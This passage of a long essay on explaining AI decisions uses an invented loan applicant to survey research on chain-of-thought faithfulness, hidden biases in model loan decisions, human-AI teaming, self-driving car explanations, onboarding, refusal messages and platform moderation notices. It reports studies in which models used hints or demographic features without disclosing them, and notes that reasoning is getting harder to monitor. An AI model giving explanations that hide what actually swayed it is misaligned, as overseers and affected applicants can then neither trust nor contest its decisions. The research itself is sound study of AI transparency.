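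Another of Young's comparisons may matter more for someone like Dana. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress in their answers what they recognised while reasoning, though part of the gap may exist because final answers are summaries. Either way, a person who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than someone who can read the reasoning.

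*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that searching a model's reasoning for mentions of the hint can mislead, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Part of this objection also applies to Dana's letter. If the lender mentioned her missed payment and left out her debt share, the letter would be incomplete, but the reason in it would be true. An omission does more harm when the lender should not have used the missing factor.

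In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such factors in a setting very close to Dana's. They had seven language models decide 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as job and university applications. Another model read a small sample of applications and proposed features that might sway a decision. The researchers then made two versions of each application, with and without the feature, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They reported a feature as a hidden influence if the flips clearly favoured one direction and the models cited the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

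In the loan task, five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than men with otherwise identical applications, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured formally written applications by 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from religious minorities 3.7 points more often (about 90 extra approvals in 2,500), but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

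Either explanation would have seemed sensible on its own. The researchers found the problem by running the model again on an altered application, which Dana can't do from her letter. However, the effects are small on average and would seldom decide a particular case. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that other differences between the altered versions may affect the direction of a bias, even though they discarded 42% of the proposed features to prevent this.

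An explanation can mention a feature and still misstate its role in the decision. Explanations from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than those from the other models, and in loan cases they sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted such a dismissal as a mention, although it would be false if the applicant's demographics had changed the decision.

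The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers expressed the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

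Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations gave some information about how it decides. The gain varied by subject, from 43% for judgements about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

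To check whether any plausible explanation would have done as well, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with the unrelated model's. Self-explanations were better in all five families, but by no more than about four percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could infer from the case and the answer.

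Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with the findings on hidden influences. An explanation that correctly names debt share as the main consideration will help people predict most loan decisions, even if it leaves out a two-point preference for women. It is useful for learning which factors most affect the model's decisions, but it is a poor way to rule out discrimination.

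Most of these experiments used older models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that the written reasoning of their newest models is becoming harder to monitor, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

### What explanations do to people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not improve people's decisions. The lender's loan officer sees the model's recommendation, reads the reasons and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments with people in this position, published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

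People with AI assistance did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (effect size 0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, nor did displaying the AI's confidence.

The relative strength of the person and the machine mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research group used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own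 opinion. If so, an explanation can help a loan officer only when the officer knows enough about lending to notice bad reasons.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants did find out.

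Feedback seems to matter for explanations. When people received explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. It did better by 0.30 when they received both, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No experiment in the set deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The idea is still plausible, because people who learn the right answers can find out which kinds of reasons accompany mistakes.

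Such feedback is hard to arrange in lending. The loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and will never learn whether a refused applicant like Dana would have repaid.

More recent experiments with generative AI look somewhat better for explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

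A larger improvement over people working alone doesn't rule out overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right, and decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
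| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 82 |

In this invented example, explanations raise her accuracy from 80% to 82%, but they also raise her rate of overreliance from 50% to 80%. She has become more willing to agree with the AI. When the AI is usually right, agreeing more often is enough to improve her overall accuracy, but more of the applicants whose cases it got wrong receive wrong decisions. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes, so an experiment has to report the cases with wrong recommendations separately.

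All this research concerns users such as the loan officer. Dana isn't judging applications, so her accuracy wouldn't show whether an explanation helps her. Researchers would instead have to measure, for example, whether she can spot an error in her file or choose a change that gets her approved next time.

### Before or after the car acts

Dana receives the decision and its explanation in the same envelope. An automated car may choose a manoeuvre several seconds before carrying it out, so it can explain braking before or after it brakes. Both explanations belong to the moment of decision, but passengers and drivers may react differently to one given before braking than to one given after.

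*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared the findings of earlier experiments in which a car explained its actions. In some, explanations given before the car acted had made people trust it more, like it better or feel less anxious. Explanations given afterwards had made no significant difference to trust or acceptance. But the experiments also differed in what the car explained, and none had tested timing systematically. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) reports that Haspiel and colleagues did compare the two timings and found that explanations given before the action promoted more trust.

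More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. A driver who relaxes because the car announces every manoeuvre may be slower to step in when it makes a bad one. Explanations given afterwards can also be useful even if they don't increase trust. In a 2018 experiment, drivers took over when the car asked them to and learned the reason only afterwards. Their trust did not rise significantly, but they felt they understood the system and the reasons for its requests better.

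An explanation given before a car acts takes some of the driver's attention away from the road. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes an experiment in which a car braked suddenly to avoid an obstacle and told drivers beforehand what it was doing, why, or both. Drivers who heard both drove most safely with the car but also had the heaviest mental workload, which could lead to confusion and anxiety. The paper still recommends explaining before the car acts. *To Explain or Not to Explain* adds that the need for an explanation varies with the situation. It proposes scoring each moment of a drive from 0 to 1 by how necessary an explanation is, so the car might give none on a clear road.

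An immediate explanation can also prepare people for a self-driving car's next mistake. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed a way to show a driver the reasons for the car's decisions as it makes them. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* quotes one of them, Eoin Kenny, who says that drivers can use this feedback to test the system instead of just wondering why the car stopped. An explanation used this way can succeed by lowering the driver's trust in situations where the car is likely to make a mistake.

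In one of the Model-U cases, by Kelley and colleagues, a driver merging onto a highway isn't ready to hand over to the car's self-driving system, which normally takes complete control there. Almost any explanation would be too much at that moment, and the system's response makes an already complicated situation more stressful. Workshop participants discuss the response's tone and timing, what information the car should have had about the driver's circumstances, and how the company should answer the driver's complaint about the explanation.

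The experiments support speaking before the car acts, but here the driver would be listening while checking mirrors and looking for a gap. The driver urgently needs to know who is steering and how to keep control, which takes a few words. The reasons for the handover can be explained after the car has settled into its lane, or before the drive begins.

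## Introductions and training before use

An explanation that a driver receives before setting off is part of onboarding. Google PAIR defines onboarding broadly, as the process of getting to know a product, which begins before a person buys or downloads it and continues indefinitely.

Suppose Dana's lender replaces its formula with a model that recommends approving or refusing each application, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The lender could introduce the model to its loan officers in five ways. The table gives an invented example of each and its results on the four tests of an explanation.

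| Kind | Example | Relevance | Faithfulness | Comprehension | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | "The model predicts missed repayments. It has no data on jobs that began in the past three months." | Passes if the limit affects the case | Passes if true of the current model | Usually passes | Passes if the officer remembers it |
| Error rates | "The model is right in 80 of 100 cases." | Fails | Does not arise | Passes, but officers may not know how to act on it | Passes if the officer remembers it |
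| Worked examples | Ten old applications, with the model's advice, its reasons and the right answer | Passes for similar cases | Passes if the reasons are faithful | Depends on the reasons | Passes if the officer remembers them |
| Supervised practice | The officer judges old applications and learns each time whether she and the model were right | Passes if she works out a pattern | Passes if the pattern is real | The trainer can check | Passes if she remembers it |
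| Message at first use | On the officer's first joint application: "The model adds both applicants' debts together." | Passes | Passes if true | Passes if short | Passes for that application |

Like a confidence score, the error rate helps loan officers decide how much to rely on the model but doesn't explain its advice. It helps more if the lender gives separate figures for, say, employed and self-employed applicants. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such details about subgroups "behaviour descriptions".

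### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction. They asked about the AI's strengths and limits, its point of view (for example, whether it tends to grade cancers severely or leniently) and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they consult for a second opinion. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students, and noted that researchers still knew little about how to introduce AI to people without a technical background.

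*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google then tried to write onboarding that met the pathologists' wishes, and found that it often didn't have the answers. Standard accuracy figures were little use to pathologists, who did not know how often they went wrong on the same kinds of case. The team therefore compared the model with general pathologists, grade by grade, and found that the model was better at telling grade group 1 cancers from the more serious grade group 2. It used this result to advise pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the assistant's opinion carefully if it suggested group 1.

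The team also warned users about mistakes that no pathologist would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous. Different engineers knew about different mistakes, and nobody had collected them. Writing the onboarding also led the developers to adjust the model to miss fewer tumours. Pathologists worried more about missed tumours than false alarms, because they could check a false alarm but might never look at a tumour the assistant had missed.

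### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

Onboarding can also aim to prevent disappointment. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested this in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* with an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails and offers to add them to the calendar. People in a pretest expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers built a version that was right only 50% of the time. They designed three introductions: a gauge showing the 50% figure, a table of four example sentences showing how the assistant classified each one, and a slider for choosing between fewer and more detections.

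In the first experiment, which had 116 participants after exclusions, people who saw the gauge expected the assistant to be about 12 percentage points less accurate than those who didn't see it. They still expected its accuracy to be higher than the 50% they had just read. The examples raised people's ratings of their own understanding, and the slider raised their feeling of control.

In the second experiment, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. It made ten mistakes for everyone, but eight were false alarms in one version and eight were missed requests in the other. People judged the version with more false alarms to be 13 points more accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that ignoring a wrong highlight takes less effort than finding a request and scheduling the meeting by hand. Telling people only the error rate can therefore prepare them badly, because two systems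 with the same rate can be very different to use.

The introductions did not significantly change how people rated the version with more false alarms. With the other version, people who saw one of the three introductions rated their acceptance of the assistant at 5.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 for people who saw none. Participants looked at the introductions for only 15 seconds on average. They liked the assistant better as a result, but did not handle the emails more accurately or quickly.

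The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, but only 18 people used that version of the assistant with the slider, and it was not significantly better than the other two introductions. Kocielnik and colleagues had fixed the assistant's answers in advance, so moving the slider apparently changed nothing. If so, people accepted the assistant more because they had a false impression of control, so a rise in acceptance is weak evidence that people understand a system.

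### Learning a model's patterns

Some tutorials teach people a pattern that a model has found, so that they can apply it themselves. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used a model that distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by people who never stayed at the hotel, and is right 86% of the time. One of its clues is the word "Chicago", because people who imagine a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it.

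Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with 480 people each. In the first, some people read guidelines for spotting fake reviews, for example that they contain more superlatives. Others judged ten sample reviews, and after each one saw the right answer and the words that had most influenced the model. A third group did both, and a fourth had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. The trained groups got about 60% right, only slightly more than the untrained group. In the group that had both guidelines and examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, but the group's advantage over the untrained group was not statistically significant.

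In the second experiment, everyone took the tutorial and most people also had help with each review. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the software highlighted words that suggested a genuine review in green and words that suggested a fake in red. Adding the model's verdict did not improve accuracy significantly further. In the third experiment, everyone had highlights but only half took a tutorial, and those who did were more accurate. For this task, help at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than the tutorial did, but the tutorial made that help more effective.

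Interviews with 16 students suggest why the tutorials did little on their own. Students who had only the guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted to keep them on screen. All 12 who saw examples wondered why particular words counted as signs of a fake. The model had also classified every example correctly, so nobody practised spotting its mistakes.

### Learning where a model fails

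Loan officers do not need to reproduce a model's reasoning if they know when to ignore its advice. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people practised on specially chosen examples, and about half of them correctly worked out where the AI tended to be wrong. Their performance improved. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to help the other half by stating the pattern in words. Their method has four steps:

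1. Record how people answer alone, and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less, than they do.
3. Have a language model describe each group, then show it cases that its description wrongly includes or leaves out, and have it revise the description.
4. Teach the groups one at a time. The learner judges a case, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then reads the description of the whole group with advice to use or ignore the AI there.

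Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. In the traffic-light task, about 50 people in each group judged 20 images.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
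| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, but advice on when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with that advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy at finding traffic lights, and people who took them and worked with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The lessons had no effect on how well people answered the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI, GPT-3.5, was much better than the people at this task, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful. The lessons may work best when people and the AI are about equally good but make different mistakes.

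Everyone in these experiments, including those without lessons, first read a card about the AI. In the traffic-light experiment, the card described the AI's training data, purpose and accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62% with one to four. People who read the card but had no lessons did no better with the AI than alone. Another group practised with feedback on groups of images that a different method had found, but never saw descriptions of those groups. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people without lessons. But the gap between their score and the 82.6% scored by people who saw descriptions is small relative to the uncertainty in both figures, so the descriptions may not explain the difference.

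### AI literacy and what people remember

Lessons about one model are of limited use with another, whereas training in AI literacy is meant to help people with AI in general. Recent experiments often measure its success by asking people to rate themselves. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), the average self-rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77 among people who used an interactive tutorial about language models, but self-ratings also rose significantly with a static version. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment with 274 American adults. About half played the part of a language model in training, and afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the other group. Trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both had heard about its limitations.

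*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on language models, but not how much. The paper calls for tests of how well students write without AI after practising with it.

In a four-week experiment reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot helped people judge whether information was true. It corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but over the four weeks they became less accurate at judging new items without it. The experiment is weak evidence about onboarding, because the chatbot was there to help people rather than train them, but it suggests that people may not learn a skill just by using an AI that has it.

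Few studies check what people remember from onboarding. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people to resist AI's mistakes by exposing them to failures. It outlines a test in which researchers would randomly assign people to this training, ordinary teaching or none, and observe how they use AI after a delay. According to the paper, the effects of similar training against misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a refresher.

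The most useful evidence on whether users remember an introduction comes from Google's prostate cancer assistant. In a study by Cai and colleagues, 20 pathologists read the onboarding slides, then reviewed biopsies over eight weeks and received a short summary every week. When asked what had been valuable, only nine of the 17 who completed the final survey mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2.

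| Accuracy | Mentioned the advice | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 71% | 69% |
| With the assistant | 78% | 72% |

The two groups were about equally accurate without the assistant, so general skill probably doesn't explain the gap between them when they used it. Differences in attention still could, because pathologists who took more care over the assistant might both use it better and remember more about it. Cai and colleagues made the comparison after the fact and do not claim that remembering the advice caused the improvement. Everyone had read the slides, so the trial also can't show how the pathologists would have done without any onboarding.

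### Explaining the benefit instead of the technology

Google PAIR's *Explain the benefit, not the technology* advises designers to focus on how AI improves a product rather than on how it works. This makes sense because people who spend 15 seconds on an introduction will not absorb an explanation of neural networks, and even pathologists could do little with accuracy figures until the team turned them into advice. Google PAIR also wants designers to run user studies to find out what people need to know, and warns that promises of "AI magic" lead people to overestimate a product. Its template for a first message includes a space for the AI's main limitation.

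However, the slogan is easier to remember than the limitation, and a company has commercial reasons to follow only the slogan. "Get a decision in minutes" might be true of Dana's lender, but it does not explain why the lender refuses anyone. The lender could keep the sentence even if it switched to a model that refused every applicant. A statement of benefits becomes promotion when no fault in the system would oblige the company to rewrite it. The template carries some of this risk because it includes the promise that the product will "change to become more relevant to you". That would be false for the lender's formula, which does not adapt to individual users.

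Users also need some facts about the technology. Google's pathology team told users that the model had learned to match visual patterns and had no explicit training in biology, because this made its stranger errors easier to understand. Google PAIR gives a simpler example, a photo-tagging tool that finds a friend's face but misses pictures of her from behind. A user who knows this can look for the pictures it missed. Designers would do better to explain the technology wherever it affects what the user should do.

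### Skipped screens and changing systems

Google PAIR says that people skip onboarding because they are eager to start. It recommends keeping onboarding short, suggesting a first action that people can undo, and introducing each feature when it becomes relevant. This advice suits a photo filter better than a lending tool, because a loan officer can't approve a loan just to try the tool out. She could practise on old applications, but the lender would have to give her time.

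Onboarding can also become inaccurate when developers update the system. Suppose a lesson teaches drivers to ignore a traffic-light detector on empty highways at night, where drivers are right in 80 of 100 cases and the detector in 60. Drivers who follow the lesson get 20 more cases right than they would by relying on the detector. If an update raises the detector's score to 95, they get 15 fewer right. Google PAIR recommends "re-boarding" people when a feature changes enough for them to notice, or when it starts to use new data. But drivers might not notice this update, and would then keep following the outdated lesson.

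### The EU's duty on AI literacy

The EU AI Act's literacy duty took effect on 2 February 2025. It required providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them, to "ensure" a level of AI competence among their staff. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded the duty in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission and member states must now "support and facilitate" providers and deployers in developing AI literacy. Cooley concludes that companies have less to prove but that the substance of the duty remains. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cooley's description of the change, because a government's duty to support training does not by itself oblige a company to provide any.

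Both wordings concern the people who work with AI, not the people it makes decisions about. Dana doesn't receive the training, so it helps her only if a trained loan officer notices that the model's advice about her is wrong.

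## Reasons given after errors, refusals and removals

When a lender doesn't notice a mistake in time, applicants depend on what it tells them afterwards. Companies often use similar wording for events that call for different responses. For example, "Something went wrong with your request" could follow an error, a refusal or a removal.

| Event | Example | What the person most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
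| No result | The lender's software can't reach the credit agency, so Dana gets no score. | Nobody has decided anything yet, and she can try again tomorrow. |
| Wrong result | Emil has never missed a payment, but his file lists one. He scores 563 instead of 588, and the lender refuses him. | Which record counted against him, and how to correct it |
| Declined request | Dana's figures are correct, and the lender refuses her at 563. | Why, and what would change the result |
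| Action against content or an account | Navigator suspends Britni's route. | What the hazard is, and how to appeal |

Dana's refusal and Britni's suspension are decisions. In both cases, the software did what its owner built it to do. If the lender calls the refusal an error, Dana may apply again with the same figures and get the same 563. If Navigator calls the suspension an error, Britni may wait for a repair that nobody is working on.

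A decision can also rest on a mistake, as the one about Emil does, and Britni's route may be safe. The company often can't tell at first whether it has made a mistake, because correct and mistaken refusals look the same from inside the system. It can still state the facts it relied on so that Emil can check them.

### The car that doesn't recognise a passenger

In the first of the Model-U cases by Kelley and colleagues, a family gets into its newly bought car and uses the identification system for the first time. The car identifies one person correctly but not another, and its explanations frustrate the family. Workshop participants discuss unnecessary content, bad timing, how to explain errors and uncertainty, and how to give users something they can do.

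If a car's recognition software finds no match for a passenger, it has detected the problem and can display "We don't recognise the person in the front seat. Choose a name or continue as a guest." But if it mistakes a daughter for her mother, it records a successful match and shows no error message. Only the family knows that anything is wrong, so the daughter needs a way to correct the mistake that is always available, such as a name on the screen that she can tap.

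An explanation of how the car compares faces can wait until the family has parked.

### What to put in a failure message

A useful message covers what happened, the cause if the company knows it, what the person can do next and how to contest the result. The lender could write to Emil: "We refused your application because our records show one missed payment. If this is wrong, send us your bank statements by 30 June, and a member of staff will review the decision."

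Sometimes the explanation for an apparent error shows that nothing failed. Google PAIR gives the example of a restaurant app that recommends only Italian restaurants to someone who rarely eats Italian food. The app searches only within one block, and she is in New York's Little Italy. Once she knows this, she can widen the search instead of correcting her preferences.

Google PAIR wants companies to explain how they will deal with a real error. If a running app recommends routes in a city that the user left last week, it can tell her that it has removed them from her list. Users should also be able to teach the system what they expected, or take over completely if another mistake could be dangerous. Companies can explain some of this before any error occurs, since people make better decisions if they already know the recovery plan.

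The cause is the hardest part to get right. Software may detect only that a step failed, and a guess about why can lead people to try to fix the wrong thing. If the lender blames Dana's internet connection when the credit agency's server is down, she may spend an evening restarting her router. The lender would help her more by saying it doesn't know the cause yet.

### Explanation, apology and silence

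In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, including when their trust was unwarranted.

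In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. No response fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Explanations ended up working about as well as apologies and promises, and denials worked worst.

Both experiments measured trust, and an apology may do as much for trust as an explanation. But an apology won't help Emil find the wrong entry in his file. A company that tests its failure messages only by asking customers how they feel could easily choose the apology, which also takes less work to write.

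### When a chatbot declines

A chatbot can decline a request in the same friendly tone it uses for everything else, so people may not notice the refusal. Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version), Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it should not deliver a worse answer while pretending to do its best.

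When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had trained the model to tell users why it was refusing and to offer safe alternatives. A reason is useful to someone who asks a chatbot about the maximum dose of a painkiller and is refused. She can ask a pharmacist either way, but if she learns that the chatbot took her question as a sign of possible self-harm, she can also correct the misunderstanding.

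A detailed reason for a refusal can also help people with bad intentions, because it shows them which part of the request to reword while pretending to correct a misunderstanding. Lenders similarly worry about applicants who game a scoring formula, but an applicant who lowers her debts to get a loan becomes a better risk, whereas someone who rewords a request for a weapon is no safer than before.

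Users may care more about getting some help than about getting reasons. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. How the chatbot responded strongly affected their opinions, while their actual motive for asking made almost no difference. Partial compliance, which means giving general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The nine language models studied rarely responded this way.

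Partial compliance can hide a refusal. Someone who gets a general answer about painkillers may not realise that the chatbot withheld the figure she needed, so the chatbot should also mention what it left out. Many other decisions don't allow partial compliance, such as when Navigator suspends a route that it classifies as dangerous.

### Removal explanations on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts that break a community's rules, but they only sometimes give a reason. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users whose posts had been removed and found that 37% did not understand why (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Users who had received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

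In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study whether explaining removals changes users' later behaviour. Many explanations taught users about the community's norms. In their regression models, explanations were associated with lower odds of a user having another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

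This is a very large study of real behaviour, but nobody assigned the explanations at random. Suppose moderators explain the rules to 100 newcomers who forgot a title tag, and silently remove posts by 100 spammers. If 20 of the newcomers and 60 of the spammers later have another post removed, the group that received explanations does far better, even if none of them read the explanations. Regression models can adjust for measured differences, such as account age, but not for a moderator's hunch that a person means well.

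*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the debating community ChangeMyView, found that users break rules increasingly often in the run-up to a removal, so part of the fall afterwards could happen anyway as they calm down. Because there is a delay between a comment and its removal, the researchers could compare the last comment a user wrote before the removal with the first one after it. They still found less rule-breaking after the removal. This is good evidence that removal itself has an effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason.

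A newer study is consistent with the 2019 one. Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits and found that people broke fewer rules and received more upvotes after a removal, according to Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*. Both effects were stronger when users had received explanations or guidelines. This study is also observational, which was the main weakness of the earlier one.

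Fewer removals may not mean better posts. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment in which users saw the relevant rules while writing. Their posts were less likely to be removed overall, but removals by human moderators did not fall significantly. Among users who submitted a post, removal by moderators was 17.7% more likely than in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that some users changed their posts just enough to get past the automatic filter. Users could do the same after reading a removal notice that names the exact trigger.

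The sender and wording of an explanation may also matter. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They defined compliant users as those who stopped breaking rules without posting much less afterwards. Compliance was most common and withdrawal least common after notices from bots, though bots may handle the kinds of mistake that users find easiest to fix. Withdrawal was most common after notices from a shared "modteam" account. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. The advice on style is tentative, because only 33 of the 480 wording effects tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

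If bots' explanations really are no worse than people's, moderators could provide them with little effort. That would answer Jhaver's question in Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community* about whether it is fair to expect unpaid moderators to take on the extra work.

Public explanations can also reach users whose own posts were not removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared users who had commented in a thread containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted more than the comparison group, but their posts were not significantly better. The researchers couldn't see who had read the explanation, so they treated commenting in the thread as a sign of having seen it.

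### Statements of reasons under EU law

Reddit's moderators can choose whether to explain a removal. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts because of illegal content or a breach of the service's terms. The duty also covers suspending payments and demotion, where a post stays up but fewer people see it. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, with an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

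*Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises what the statement must contain. If Navigator operated in the EU, its one-sentence notice to Britni would fall well short.

| Required information | Britni's notice |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | Names the route and the suspension, but "temporarily" gives no end date |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Missing |
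| Whether the service used automated means | Missing |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | "Safety concerns", with no rule and no hazard |
| How to seek redress | Missing |

Article 17 also requires the statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out that the law gives no benchmark for this, so companies decide for themselves how specific to be.

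### What platforms write in the public database

Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The database leaves out personal data, the content itself and the options for redress, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements that the largest platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023.

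Of these statements, 99.8% gave a breach of the platform's own terms as the ground for the decision, and 0.2% cited illegality. A platform's terms can be quite specific, so a statement that cites them isn't necessarily vague. TikTok, for instance, often named "Harassment and Bullying". But Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time, and the optional field for a link to the rule was empty in 99.9% of cases.

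The clearest evidence comes from the mandatory field for the facts and circumstances of the decision, where platforms can write up to 5,000 characters.

| Platform | What it usually wrote about the facts |
|---|---|
| Google Shopping | A standard list of what it considers in reviews, such as product data and website quality (99.5% of statements) |
| TikTok | That the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative (98.5%) |
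| Facebook and Instagram | One of two sentences, such as "This content was determined to violate terms of use" |
| AliExpress | Details of the case, such as a wrongly selected brand name |

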